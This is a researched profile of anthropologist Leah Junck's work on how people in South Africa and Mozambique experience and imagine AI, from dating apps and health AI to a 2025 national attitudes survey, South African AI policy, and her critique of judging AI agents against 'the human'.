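# Leah Junck on how people in Africa experience and imagine AI

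## From dating apps to health AI: Junck's work up to early 2025

Leah Davina Junck is a digital anthropologist who studies how people live with digital technology, mostly by spending time with them and listening. She is head of research at the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG), a think tank that Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke founded in South Africa in 2024. She often examines the gap between how people understand and use AI and how companies, donors and governments describe it. Her first-hand evidence comes mostly from South Africa, and before 2025 nearly all of it came from Cape Town, so it is not evidence about Africa as a whole.

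Junck's profile at HUMA, the Institute for Humanities in Africa at the University of Cape Town, lists a first degree in African languages and literature, an honours thesis on male refugees in Cape Town who did sex work, a master's thesis on neighbourhood crime patrols and a doctorate on the dating app Tinder. She also worked as a journalist in Germany, according to The Media Online, and did health policy research at the University of KwaZulu-Natal. She first studied AI after her doctorate, in a postdoctoral fellowship at HUMA, where she researched its role in medical training in Mozambique with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Her author's note at Allegra Lab, an anthropology website, traces the neighbourhood, Tinder and Mozambique work to a single interest in how computing affects people's ability to relate to each other.

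### Suspicion and Tinder in Cape Town

Ethnography is the study of people's lives through long observation and conversation in their own setting. Junck did the research for her master's thesis in Observatory, a Cape Town suburb (unrelated to the African Observatory on Responsible AI, discussed below) where residents patrolled against crime. She published the work in 2019 as *Cultivating Suspicion*. In *Gradual Realities* (2024), she returns to it and describes affluent areas that spend heavily on alarms, private security and watch groups, in a city where whom people trust still depends heavily on who looks white and middle class. She suggests that such areas could be read as algorithms, or step-by-step recipes for deciding who belongs. This metaphor helps explain how she went from studying street patrols to writing about software.

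People also sort strangers on Tinder, but faster. A user posts a few pictures and perhaps a short biography, then swipes right to accept other profiles and left to reject them. Two people who accept each other can start to talk. In 2018 Junck opened a profile that stated her research purpose, carried the university's logo and offered coffee to anyone willing to discuss their experiences. Over two years she worked with 25 people aged 21 to 63, almost as many women as men. One of them, an English teacher whom Junck calls Emily, compared meeting people offline to a shop with everything laid out clearly, and Tinder to a shop with everything on one rail. Others also contrasted "organic" meetings with an app they felt lacked realness. Yet all 25 kept deleting Tinder and downloading it again.

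Junck explains why people return to dating apps that keep disappointing them by using the idea of a "technology contract". She borrows it from the anthropologist Katrien Pype, who developed it from Bennetta Jules-Rosette's 1990 work on computer education in Ivory Coast and Kenya. On this view, people negotiate what a technology is for in light of what others say about it, and the arrangement holds only if it fits that public talk. Junck's participants made a new contract with each download, bringing to it the hurt from their last attempt and a revised idea of what they wanted. Her thesis, *Down the rabbit hole* (2021), describes people who used dating apps as extensions of themselves while dismissing what happened there as less than real. Her summary for newspaper readers, *Tinder use in Cape Town reveals the paradox of modern dating* (2022), instead attributes the trouble to a narrow idea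 of dating as an erotic encounter that must produce an immediate spark.

The app also affected Junck herself. More people volunteered than she could meet, so she swiped left on willing participants because of their demographic group, with what she calls a sour feeling in her gut. Then Tinder banned her. In *Leah Junck takes the page 99 test* (2022), she guesses that the company's content regulators did it and that no user had complained. She also admits that the prospect of intimacy with so many research subjects had sped her up, much as swiping speeds up users.

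The sample of 25 people was small and skewed. All of them were middle class in local terms and lived in well-serviced areas, in one of the world's most unequal societies. Many hoped that Junck could tell them how to use Tinder better. The study can't show how common their habits were, but it can help explain behaviour that a company's own data would only record. For example, a usage log records a deletion but doesn't show whether the person has given up on the app or is between two contracts.

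### What a technical test cannot show

Junck's article *'But what for?'* takes its title from a question somebody asked about her approach at her first digital humanities conference. She read the question as a sign of how scholars keep separating what they can quantify from everyday experience.

To test a diagnostic model, an engineer takes images with known diagnoses and counts how often the model gets them right. Ethnography can't replace this essential testing, but a model can pass and still fail in a clinic. The scoping review *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* describes how poor connectivity and cost hindered the use of a tool in Zambia that screens for diabetic eye disease. Ethnographers can also find faults in the data itself. Min'enhle Ncube, also of the University of Cape Town, studied the data behind DawaMom, a maternal health app in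 Zambia and neighbouring countries. The Mozilla Foundation's *Addressing AI Bias in Maternal Healthcare in Southern Africa* (2024) reports Ncube's warning that such tools risk repeating bias because their datasets leave out culturally relevant practices and knowledge. A test set drawn from the same data would leave out the same things, so the test wouldn't reveal the problem.

Junck's other main tool is the sociotechnical imaginary, which Tech Policy Press lists among her research interests. The term means a shared picture of the future that people expect a technology to bring, which shapes what they build and fund. An imaginary can have effects before there is a system to test, because ministries and donors have to decide what to fund. Researchers can study it through speeches and funding calls, or by asking the people whose work is supposed to change. One of Junck's colleagues at HUMA,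 Ralph Borland, planned workshops in South African and Brazilian hospitals where doctors, nurses, cleaners and security guards would tell stories and play roles to show what they thought AI would do to their jobs. Researchers in the wider HUMA programme asked what kinds of hospital Africa would need and whose idea of a human being programmers would write into the software. Studying imaginaries does not show whether a given tool works, because people can have an absurd picture of a useful machine.

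### "Burlesque crossroad visions"

Junck applied these tools to health AI in June 2022 in *Burlesque crossroad visions*, a paper for a conference panel on the politics and ethics of data mining in the Global South.

Junck starts by calling public talk about AI distracting, because it skips the question of how people understand AI in the first place. She thinks this question needs to be asked early because people's understandings frame how they deal with the technology, both face to face and at larger scale. In her view, those dealings can reproduce existing power relations and what she calls structural violence, meaning harm that social arrangements cause without anyone using physical force.

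The paper takes its title from Junck's next criticism. She argues that in "postcolonial" countries such as Mozambique (the quotation marks are hers), the usual ways of conceiving data, digitisation and "AI solutions" in health care are tied up with burlesque visions of a historical crossroads. By this she means caricatures of development that recall colonial pasts. She does not describe the crossroads in detail, but the plainest reading is that a country must choose between failing hospitals and a future built on data, with outsiders directing the way. She contrasts this caricature with the nuanced ways in which people may understand and embody data and code.

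Junck writes that setting out to study AI in health brought her back to the central question of her dating research, which was how people form relationships amid powerful stories about technology and development. In a companion piece on dating, *Equivocally Tinder*, she objects that talk of digitisation wrongly treats technologies as autonomous and so hides how people draw on existing habits. Tinder did not remake love in Cape Town by itself, and the same reasoning applies to AI in a Maputo clinic. Anyone who talks as though AI alone will remake the clinic is overlooking the nurses.

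Foreign donors provide more than half of Mozambique's national health care budget, according to the University of Chicago's page on *Medicine in the Meantime*, another scholar's study of care there. The page also describes aid projects with very different ideas of what care is and who gives it. Because donors fund so much of the system, their ideas about the future have unusual influence.

Still, Junck presents the argument as her thinking when she started on the topic. The abstract contains no interviews, hospital visits or observations from Mozambique, and it names no government plan, company or donor as a source of the caricature. She claims only that people *may* understand data in nuanced ways. For Mozambique, that is an expectation carried over from middle-class daters in Cape Town. It is a reasonable one, since anthropologists nearly always find more nuance than promotional accounts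 do, but the paper is not evidence of what Mozambican patients or health workers think of AI.

### Care and improvisation

At the end of the abstract, Junck writes that AI in caregiving challenges how we think of privacy, compassion, trust and care itself. She calls for inquiry into which conceptions of care and well-being developers should and should not encode. She leaves that question open, and comes closest to answering it in *How to use health technologies to "kill one little deer in the dark forest"* (2023), an essay about her mother for Allegra Lab.

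Her mother had a visible irregularity on one breast, but a mammogram and an ultrasound showed nothing unusual. Her gynaecologist of many years, whom Junck calls Dr Schäfer, knew of an earlier breast cancer and sent her for an MRI anyway, which surprised the doctor who did it. The MRI showed something. The surgeon normally used ultrasound to guide the biopsy needle, but the ultrasound still picked up nothing, so he took five samples more or less by guesswork. He was the one who described the procedure in terms of a dark forest and a deer. The samples were useless, and the doctors finally got an accurate one by placing a wire in the breast during another MRI.

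The essay is better than a complaint about machines because Junck considers how AI could have helped her mother as well as how it could have failed her. She had been reading sceptical books about AI, yet she wished for an algorithm that could guide the surgeon using the MRI's coordinates. She then imagines the same case with decisions based only on automated analysis of the mammogram. Her mother would never have had the MRI, because the earlier images were negative and the visible signs on her skin would not have counted.

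From this she draws the idea of expert improvisation, the ability, grounded in expertise, to depart from the script when a case demands it. So she would want care to let doctors act on hunches about patients they know, and to include a feedback loop in which somebody is accountable to the patient. She would reject care as a checklist, where a negative image ends the investigation. She puts little blame on the equipment. The worst failures in her account are by people, such as the surgeon who said that the finding could be "anything" and the staff who left her mother to chase her own results by phone.

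Junck's closing claim, that nobody can digitally outsource expert improvisation, has a weak point. Dr Schäfer improvised largely from the medical record, which a computer can read. A system that weighed the history of cancer together with the images might well have ordered the same MRI. The claim also relies on a description of AI that no longer fits. In early 2023, Junck could still describe it as fast and precise at specific tasks but unable to do a range of them. The point about answerability holds up better, because a model that suggested the right scan would still leave open who rings the patient.

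### From fellowship to think tank

By May 2024 Junck was writing for the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG). Its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists three pieces under her name alone up to February 2025, on community engagement, on anthropology and tech failures, and on digital anthropology's part in fair technology. Most of the rest is joint work, so from here on it is harder to say which arguments are hers. She is the third of nine authors on a survey of AI in Africa that Meta commissioned, and the last of three on a report about technology policy and democracy in five African countries for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She also worked on the 2024 Global Index on Responsible AI, which scores 138 countries and jurisdictions, and on a paper about labour protections.

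GCG's main vehicle for research on the continent, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, is older than GCG. AI4D, a Canadian and British funding programme for AI and development, lists it under Research ICT Africa, a policy institute, with Rachel Adams as principal investigator. South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council has also listed it, with Adams as its leader. Research ICT Africa was still posting about the Observatory in late 2023. Adams and Adeleke set up GCG a few months later, and GCG's *Our Projects* now lists the Observatory as a GCG project, so it seems to have moved with Adams.

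The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) names Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as funders of both the Observatory and the Index. The first year's funders also included the Gates Foundation, Meta, the Atlantic Council, the German development agency GIZ and the University of Cape Town. Google and the philanthropic organisation Luminate were among the second year's partners on particular projects. This list is awkward, though not unusual, for a researcher who studies how companies and donors talk about AI. Two of the three policy briefs that Meta commissioned dealt with open-source AI, and Meta has released open models of its own. Readers of those briefs should know this, though it doesn't prove that Meta influenced what GCG wrote.

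### Generative AI in Gates-funded projects

Gates Foundation funding brought Junck into contact with working projects. In August 2023 the Gates Foundation (2023) announced nearly 50 grants to researchers in low- and middle-income countries who were building health and development tools on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. GeekWire's *Gates Foundation selects 48 projects for AI Grand Challenge grants* reports that the 48 grants were worth up to $100,000 each and up to $5 million in total, compared with the $3 million the foundation had first planned.

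The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) then led a consortium with Digital Futures Lab in India and the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro. The consortium helped the grantees turn their work into journal articles, which resulted in more than 50 drafts. GCG also drew on this support work for its own study, in which it set out to examine whether generative AI is useful for social and economic problems in these countries, whether it is safe to use there, and what prevents safe, fair and inclusive use.

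*Nature Computational Science* published *Mapping the potential and limitations of using generative AI technologies* on 23 February 2026, according to Oxford's record. The Gates Foundation funded the peer-reviewed review article, and Junck is the third of its 75 authors, after Adams and Adeleke. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues see considerable potential for generative AI to speed up progress towards some of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, but also considerable obstacles to making AI tools that fit local conditions. They give no clear verdict on safety in their summary, but argue that the experience of local projects can strengthen rights-based safeguards against harm and that policymakers need more evidence from places with few resources.

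The article added peer review and the pooled experience of people who had tried to build these tools. It is weaker as a measure of success, because it draws on the lessons of researchers who themselves use generative AI for these problems, and the foundation that backed the grantees also paid for the review. These researchers know best what went wrong in practice, but they can't be relied on for an unbiased success rate.

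### Do working projects answer the charge of caricature?

Some health AI in Africa is clearly useful. Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI to fill the global health care gap* (2026) describes a project in Uganda where Makerere University's AI Health Lab and its partners use AI-guided ultrasound so that community health workers without specialist training can capture and interpret basic fetal images. This image guidance is a different branch of AI from the language models that the Gates grants funded. There is also a real need for health AI. Nigeria has roughly one pathologist for every 500,000 people, against a global average of one for every 25,000.

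Junck argues that people promote AI using a caricature of the countries it is meant for. She does not say that AI is useless in African clinics, so the Ugandan project does not count heavily against her, since a good ultrasound tool can still be promoted with a bad story. Examples of this story are easy to find. In *Governing in the Age of AI* (2025), Rishon Chimboza and Nzioka Waita tell African leaders that AI is "the single greatest opportunity to accelerate development" and contrast it with traditional development models, which they say are failing to keep pace. This is close to the fork in the road that Junck had described three years earlier.

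The story can also harm projects that work. Practitioners at the Frontier Tech Hub, who build AI tools, make a complaint close to Junck's. They have tested AI in poorer settings in 24 countries over ten years, and they report that breakthroughs rarely come from the algorithm. One of their health teams, in the Philippines, began with a utopian pitch about predictive AI, and the Hub warns that such hype shuts down the debate health care needs.

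The evidence does challenge the scope of Junck's charge. Not all public talk is caricature, since a Global Voices article that fully supports health AI says outright that the technology will not produce more doctors. Nor is the grand vision always foreign. *Africa's AI Path to Health Impact*, an essay in the African magazine *The Republic*, opens with a patient meeting a robot called Osadebe, which is about to perform the procedure and already knows the patient's favourite musicians. The essay asks whether Africa can use AI to "leap ahead". This could also be called a caricature, but calling it colonial would take more argument. Such language is hard to avoid in any case. The summary of the 2026 review, which lists Junck third, also speaks of accelerating progress, though it gives the obstacles equal room.

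## What South Africans know, hope and fear about AI: the 2025 survey

In her 2022 paper on Mozambique, Junck complained that public discussion of AI skips the question of how people understand it. *Beyond the hype* (Junck, Maliti and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question with a national sample in South Africa. It reports the answers to a block of AI questions in the South African Social Attitudes Survey (SASAS), which the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC) has run every year since 2003. The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) designed the questions through its African Observatory on Responsible AI. The HSRC's record names seven authors: Leah Junck, Imani Maliti, B. Roberts, O. Ayodele, P. Plantinga, Rachel Adams and Fola Adeleke. GCG's latest annual report credits only Junck and Maliti, and says Junck led the research.

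Fieldworkers interviewed 3,095 people aged 16 and over for the 2024/25 round. They worked in towns and rural areas across all nine provinces, and spoke whichever official language the respondent preferred. Some questions offered fixed answers and others let people reply in their own words. Adams, who runs GCG, writes of "thousands of hours of interviews" in the annual report. That is plausible for the whole questionnaire, since the HSRC says SASAS interviews for a 2022 study of attitudes to science took an hour each. But the survey also covered other topics, so each person spent much less time than that talking about AI.

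### How many people know the term

Junck and Adams presented the results to general readers in a question-and-answer article for The Conversation, *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). The survey found that 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little. For this combined 73%, Junck and Adams write, the term "barely registers". Adams's foreword to the annual report rounds this down to about two-thirds. Most of what people knew came from social media. Only 4% had learned about AI through formal education and 2% through work or professional training.

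The 37% of respondents who had never heard of AI come from a sample of 3,095 people, so the true share could differ by chance. For a simple random sample, in which fieldworkers pick each person independently, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 / 3,095), or about 1.7 percentage points. That would put the true share between 35.3% and 38.7%. Household surveys rarely work this way, because fieldworkers visit several homes in one area to reduce travel. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so a second interview on the same street adds less information than one in a new town. If this clustering doubled the variance, the margin would grow to about 2.4 points, and the low end of the range would still be above a third.

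A separate survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, produced a similar figure. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on 25 countries, including South Africa, where Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face in early 2025. Of these South Africans, 34% had heard or read nothing at all about AI, 31% a little and 30% a lot. Pew interviewed about 1,200 people per country on average outside the United States, so chance alone could explain the three-point gap between its 34% and the 37% in SASAS.

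The Pew figures are also a reason not to generalise the South African result to the whole continent. In South Africa, 30% of people had heard a lot about AI, compared with 17% in Nigeria and 12% in Kenya. GCG hopes to repeat its study in other African countries.

*Beyond the hype* pays particular attention to gender, but Junck and Adams gave only national totals in their article, which don't show who has not heard of AI. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) found that in every country surveyed, people who are online almost constantly are more likely to have heard a lot about AI. More education goes with more awareness in most countries, and men are more aware than women in about half. In every one of the 25 countries except South Africa, adults under 35 were significantly more likely than those over 50 to have heard a lot about AI. Yet younger South Africans show the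 strongest adoption in a survey by Cisco and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, according to iAfrica. Perhaps older people hear about AI on the news without ever trying it.

### What they hope and what worries them

Nearly 47% of SASAS respondents thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, and 40% leaned neither way. But only about 27% of the sample could have known more than "very little" about AI. Junck and Adams do not specify whether interviewers put the question about AI's effect to everybody or only to those who had heard of AI. If they asked everybody, at least 20 of the 47 percentage points came from people who knew very little about AI or had never heard of it. If they asked only those who had heard of it, the approving group was about 30% of the whole sample. Junck and Adams stress that opinion is still forming, and it would be a mistake to treat the 47% as a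 settled endorsement.

Pew found more worry when it asked South Africans how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. 30% were more concerned than excited, 18% were more excited than concerned and 42% felt both equally. Both results can be right, since somebody can expect a technology to do good overall and still be nervous about it, but a company or minister who quotes only the 47% is choosing the question that drew the more favourable answers.

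SASAS respondents worried that machines would replace or devalue them, but they also hoped that AI would create jobs over the next ten years. Both could happen, since AI could take one person's job and create a job for someone else. Respondents looked to big technology companies for jobs and internet connections. They also feared that scammers would target them, a more immediate worry than most of those raised in debates about the future of AI.

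Junck and Adams describe trust in government and big tech as "measured and pragmatic". Respondents trusted the government most when it used AI in areas such as health and education, but they also wanted limits there. They objected to AI carrying out care tasks unsupervised, and they wanted to preserve learning based on human experience. This may mean that people will accept AI in a public clinic as long as they can expect a nurse to stay in the room. Junck drew a similar conclusion from her mother's biopsy, where she wanted a person to remain answerable for the patient.

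A survey of 800 South Africans by the consultancy Human8 had similar results. ITWeb reports that 63% felt AI improved their daily lives and 62% feared that the human touch would disappear as AI advanced, so at least a quarter must have held both views.

Respondents mentioned children mainly in connection with social media. They worried about data privacy there and about children seeing harmful content, and they wanted guardrails and human oversight. Most people also learn about AI through social media, so they have reason to distrust their main source of information. Junck and Adams give no percentages for any of these worries, so their article doesn't show whether more people fear scams than unemployment.

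### Have 70% of South Africans used a chatbot?

In January 2026 Google published very different results from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for the company. Malinga (2026), in *AI use in SA surges across learning, work, life decisions*, reported that 70% of South African adults surveyed had used an AI chatbot. If 70% of all adults have used one and 37% of people have never heard of AI, then at least 7% must have used a chatbot without having heard of AI. That is possible, but there are simpler explanations for the difference between the surveys.

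The survey's main limitation is that Ipsos ran it online. This excluded people without an internet connection, who are the least likely to have used a chatbot. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI*, on an earlier wave of the same research, specifies the online population in its headline. Whitehead (2026), in *South Africa’s AI Future Is Leaving Millions Behind*, points to low computer ownership and uneven digital skills as barriers for many people. If, for illustration, three-quarters of adults resembled the people Ipsos reached and none of the rest had ever used a chatbot, about 53% of all adults would have used one.

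The questions and dates differ too. Somebody who had tried a chatbot once counts among the 70%, but could truthfully have told a SASAS interviewer that they knew very little about AI. The SASAS interviews ended before Ipsos began its survey on 22 September 2025, and use was rising fast. iAfrica puts the increase since 2023 at 25 percentage points, which implies a starting figure of 45%. (Malinga's "25% increase" would imply 56%, so it looks like a mistake.) In the wave in between, 55% said they had used generative AI in the previous year. That question was slightly different, but the upward trend is believable because all three waves sampled similar people.

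The Ipsos respondents were also more trusting. Of them, 88% were confident that technology companies could oversee AI in the public interest, compared with 58% who trusted government oversight. Only 63% believed that AI companies were introducing the technology responsibly, so at least about a quarter of the sample trusted companies to oversee AI but did not think they were introducing it responsibly. Google sells a chatbot and had an interest in a positive result, which is a reason to read the questions closely, but the online sample is enough to explain much of the gap with SASAS.

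Two other surveys show how much the results depend on who is asked. Polity's *More than three-quarters of people in South Africa say AI is useful* (2025) reports that figure for respondents in South Africa to the OECD and Cisco survey. If 37% of the country has never heard of AI, no more than 63% could call it useful, so that survey probably reached a better-informed group. The security company Kaspersky surveyed only people who already used AI, and 83% of them used it at least several times a week. AfricaBusiness.com's *South African AI Users Report Frequent Use but Uneven Safety Habits* (2026), which published the Kaspersky results, cautions against treating them as a measure of national adoption.

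| Survey | Fieldwork | Who answered, and how | Finding | Good evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASAS (Junck and colleagues) | 2024/25 round | 3,095 people aged 16 and over, nationally representative, with interviewers | 37% had never heard of AI | How many people know the term |
| Pew (Poushter and colleagues) | January to April 2025 | Nationally representative adults, face to face | 34% had heard nothing about AI | An independent check on awareness |
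| Google/Ipsos (Malinga) | 22 September to 10 October 2025 | 1,000 adults aged 18 and over, online | 70% had used a chatbot | Use among people who are online |
| Kaspersky (AfricaBusiness.com) | March 2026 | 364 AI users aged 18 to 65, online | 83% used AI several times a week or more | Habits of existing users |

SASAS and Pew are much better guides to awareness in the country as a whole. Neither result includes an estimate of how many South Africans use AI, and the 70% can't be used as one.

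### Using AI without the word

Junck and Adams note that AI already works in the background in credit scoring, health care and social media moderation. Someone turned down for a loan by a bank's software has encountered AI, whether or not they know the term. People may also knowingly use an AI product, such as a phone assistant that helps them write a letter, without connecting it with "artificial intelligence". Translation could make that connection less likely, because the formal term in an official language may be less familiar than an English brand name. A follow-up question naming a few common products would show how many of the 37% use them.

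Use without much understanding is common elsewhere. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) summarises a global study in which 66% of respondents used AI regularly and on purpose, while about half did not feel they understood it or knew when it was in use. So the 73% in SASAS means that most South Africans would struggle to debate AI in the terms that companies and officials use, not that 73% of them live without it.

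A questionnaire may miss what an anthropologist looks for. Junck trained as an ethnographer, and she could spend two years with 25 Tinder users working out why they kept deleting the app and coming back. A fixed answer such as "largely positive" lumps together a student who likes chatbots and a grandmother who hopes for a better clinic. The open questions in SASAS help, but an interviewer with a long list of topics can't return the next week to ask what somebody meant. Still, the survey found that more than a third of the country had not heard of AI, which 25 conversations in middle-class Cape Town could not have shown.

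The survey also gives some reason to doubt Junck's 2022 expectation that people may understand data and code in nuanced ways. Many South Africans had no picture of AI, at least under that name. They may still have subtle ideas about banks, clinics, phones and being watched, and long interviews with some of the 37% would be the way to find out. For now, the shared pictures of the future that Junck studies seem to belong mostly to a minority who follow AI.

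### Would AI literacy help?

AI literacy means knowing enough about AI to recognise it, use it and question its use. Junck and Adams want to build it on shared language and everyday concerns and hopes, so that people can relate AI to their own experience. They mention a free online course from the Indian Institute of Technology for teachers, who can then pass on what they learn. They also want information to reach older people and others who feel left out, which schools alone can't do. Their most appealing example is a play about a robot, *The Final Spring*, created by the University of the Western Cape with a theatre company and a high school. They think companies should build AI with local communities, while civil society groups and researchers should track harms and speak out when nobody takes responsibility for them.

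The advice fits the findings, since people who worry about scams will probably pay more attention to a lesson on recognising a cloned voice than to a lecture on neural networks. The Kaspersky results also suggest that practice alone does not teach caution, because fewer than half of those frequent users always took precautions with AI services.

It is unclear whether the remedies work. Junck and Adams do not report what the play's audience learned or what the Indian teachers passed on. GCG reports that more than 1,000 people registered for its free online course on responsible AI, which shows demand, but people can sign up without finishing or learning anything. Self-assessment is not much better as evidence. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, only two in five people had any training or education related to AI, yet three in five said they could use it effectively. A small trial would be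 more informative. It could test pupils before the play and some months after it, and compare them with pupils at a similar school who had not seen it.

In the Ipsos survey, 90% of respondents wanted to learn more about AI, but they were already online, and a free internet course will also recruit mostly people who are online. The people who had never heard of AI would have to learn about it somewhere else, perhaps on the radio or at a clinic. This makes the play a better model than the course, even though a play reaches few people at a time.

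Greater literacy would not necessarily make the public keener on AI. Pew found that, within countries, people with less education were generally more worried than excited. But in the United States, 47% of people had heard a lot about AI and 50% were mainly concerned about it, while in South Africa both figures were 30%. Junck and Adams argue for literacy mostly on the grounds that public debate is impossible without it, and that argument holds even if better-informed people turn out to be more critical. The argument is harder to reconcile with their worry that fears about jobs will overshadow more hopeful views, since some of those fears may be correct.

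### The national policy in late 2026

When Junck and Adams published their findings in September 2025, South Africa had a policy framework and was moving towards a national AI strategy. They hoped public opinion would start to inform decisions about AI policy. As of early December 2026, the country still has no national AI policy. Whitehead (2026) recounts in *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* that the government published a draft for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. In August, McLeod (2026) noted in *South Africa's AI policy collapse shows up in World Bank report* that the country was missing from a list of economies with a national AI strategy.

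The government has since changed its approach and now plans to issue guidelines and let individual sectors write their own strategies, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy*. This could suit the survey's findings, because people had specific views about care, education and children even when they knew little about AI in general. It could also spread the decisions across many documents that few people will see. The redraft should reach cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, according to van Rooyen (2026) in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*.

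South Africa may have an AI action plan before the public sees the policy. President Cyril Ramaphosa announced the plan after a week-long visit to the United States, and on 20 November he gave the government 90 days to produce it, which puts the deadline around 18 February 2027. SAnews' *Government to develop AI action plan* (2026) describes it as a way to turn lessons from Silicon Valley into practical results. Ramaphosa also called for safeguards and independent evaluation. He took at least 30 students on the trip to meet technology companies, which is a form of AI education, but far from one based on the daily concerns of people who have never heard the term "AI".

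Members of Parliament know little more about the redraft than the public does. Whitehead (2026) reports in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that officials working on the redraft told the communications committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it. MPs are now considering whether South Africa needs a dedicated AI Act.

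## Why Junck objects to "human" as the standard for AI agents

People who answered the 2025 South African survey did not want AI to carry out care tasks unsupervised. In November 2025, two months after Junck published that finding, GCG published her essay on AI agents, *Almost Human? The Quiet Politics of Frontier AI*. Agents are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Junck objects to the habit of measuring them against "the human", and worries about what it could mean for people whom others already treat as less than fully human. She leaves aside how well agents work.

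### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, her argument runs like this:

1. Promoters present AI agents as partners that act like us. They imagine them in warehouses and financial markets, but also as carers, therapists and even simulations of dead relatives.
2. A machine can copy or replace "the human" only if the word names something fixed.
3. It doesn't. In practice, societies grant humanity by degrees, and with it the standing to act and be heard. Refugees wait in bureaucratic limbo. Institutions lower the moral status of people who commit crimes. Violence against sex workers seldom draws much protest. Institutions often ignore women's experience, and the law by default treats children and people with mental disabilities as less able to act for themselves.
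4. A system that imitates human judgement can absorb these rankings, which are hard to notice because they look normal.
5. When an unjust outcome comes to light, people call it data bias or algorithmic error and look for a technical repair.
6. So nobody owes the injured person an account. We hold people liable because we believe that they understood what they were doing and could have chosen otherwise. We expect neither of AI, which in Junck's words "is designed to serve and not to owe".

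Junck knows about refugees and sex workers from her honours thesis. Her other examples are more mixed. A five-year-old who can't sign a contract is just as human as an adult, and the rule mostly protects the child. Junck accepts that people need not see children as "lesser humans", but she still doesn't separate how much a person matters from which decisions that person may make.

The move from the third step to the fourth also needs support. Software can copy an accountant adding up invoices without ranking anyone's humanity, however much people disagree about who counts as human. The rankings enter through records of how people have judged other people. In *Artificial intelligence* (Cearns, 2026), the anthropologist Jennifer Cearns describes a UK local government that used commercial software to combine data from several agencies into a risk profile of each child. A parent's money troubles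 or mental illness could affect the profile. People disputed whether the software should inform social workers or replace their decisions. The software was a prediction tool, but an agent with the same data could also act on the profile.

### What conviviality adds

Junck takes the idea that humanness is never finished from Francis Nyamnjoh, a Cameroonian anthropologist at the University of Cape Town. In *ICTs as Juju* (2020), an essay for Global Dialogue, Nyamnjoh describes growing up with the belief that nature, people and everything people do are incomplete. People therefore extend themselves through others and objects, but this never makes them complete, and it leaves them indebted to whoever helped.

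Conviviality is his term for living with difference through mutual dependence and improvisation, without fixed identities. In the abstract of a lecture, *Incompleteness* (2015), he writes that people should draw on one another "never as a ploy to becoming complete". In *Convivial Scholarship in an Incomplete World* (Mohan and Nyamnjoh, 2024), he also quotes a proverb from the Cameroon Grassfields, "one person's child is only in the womb", which means that once born, the child belongs to other people too.

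Debt is central to the story Nyamnjoh retells in *Reimagining African scholarship* (2024), from Amos Tutuola's novel *The Palm-Wine Drinkard*. A skull borrows the finest body parts he can find, becomes a "complete gentleman" and wins a king's daughter, then returns the parts and pays what he owes. Nyamnjoh asks his audience to imagine a skull who keeps the parts and claims that the lenders owe him. He also imagines a modern skull who researches the princess on dating apps.

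For Junck, conviviality implies that engineers can't solve the problem by writing a better definition of "human" and building to that. No definition would be final, because people become who they are through relationships that keep changing. The idea of debt explains what she thinks is missing when a machine stands in for a nurse or an official. The machine takes over the task, but nobody takes over the obligation that came with it. An AI system built from other people's writing and past decisions also looks rather like the skull who keeps the parts, though Junck doesn't use that story.

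Nyamnjoh's ideas can also be used against Junck's objection. He lists artificial intelligence alongside washing machines and smartphones as things people use to extend themselves. In *Incompleteness, mobility and conviviality* (2023), he asks readers to imagine humans and digital technologies without binary oppositions. If no identity is fixed, somebody could welcome an AI agent as one more incomplete partner. Junck does not address this argument. The best answer in Nyamnjoh's own work is a proverb he borrows from the novelist Chinua Achebe, about a little bird that dances on the path while its drummer is in the bush nearby. Nyamnjoh uses it to introduce the hidden aids behind human powers. Applied to AI agents, it means that anyone who sees one act should look for the company behind it.

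### Why African settings raise the stakes

Junck thinks the harm may be greater in African settings, where access is unequal, infrastructure is fragile and people have histories of marginalisation. She adds that researchers know little about how people on the continent relate to technology. She gives no examples, but other scholars do. In *Incompleteness as a framework for convivial scholarship and practice in healing* (2024), Nyamnjoh writes of "hierarchies of humanity" during the Covid-19 pandemic. After two French doctors' remarks about where to test vaccines caused a row over racism, he asks whether Africans should be last in line for protective equipment and first in line for vaccine trials. Lee (2025), in *African Studies Keyword*, makes a similar criticism of chatbots and robots, in which whiteness is often the mark of the human even though they rely on African labour and minerals.

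Both show that people rank humanity across continents as well as within countries, but not that the same agent would do more damage in Lusaka than in Leeds. The better reason to expect more damage in Lusaka is practical: a wrong decision does more harm where appeals are slow and connections poor, and a person who has never heard of AI is unlikely to ask whether software made the decision.

"African settings" is also a broad category. Thiel, who also draws on Nyamnjoh, points out in *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI* that digital technology has affected Africans unequally depending on their gender, class and ability. A lawyer and an asylum seeker in Johannesburg, for example, run very different risks.

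### An invented refugee case

Suppose a government department buys an agent to handle refugee applications. The seller calls it a digital caseworker that will free officials for the hard cases. The agent reads each file, questions the applicant, checks the answers against reports on their home country and drafts a decision. It was trained on ten years of decisions by officials who tended to disbelieve people who told their story out of order.

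A woman gives one date at the border and another at her interview, as frightened people do, and the AI agent recommends refusing her application. A year later, a newspaper notices a pattern in the refusals. The department announces that it has found bias in the data, the supplier retrains the model, and the department refuses fewer people. The woman never learns why officials distrusted applicants like her, and nobody makes up for the year she spent in limbo.

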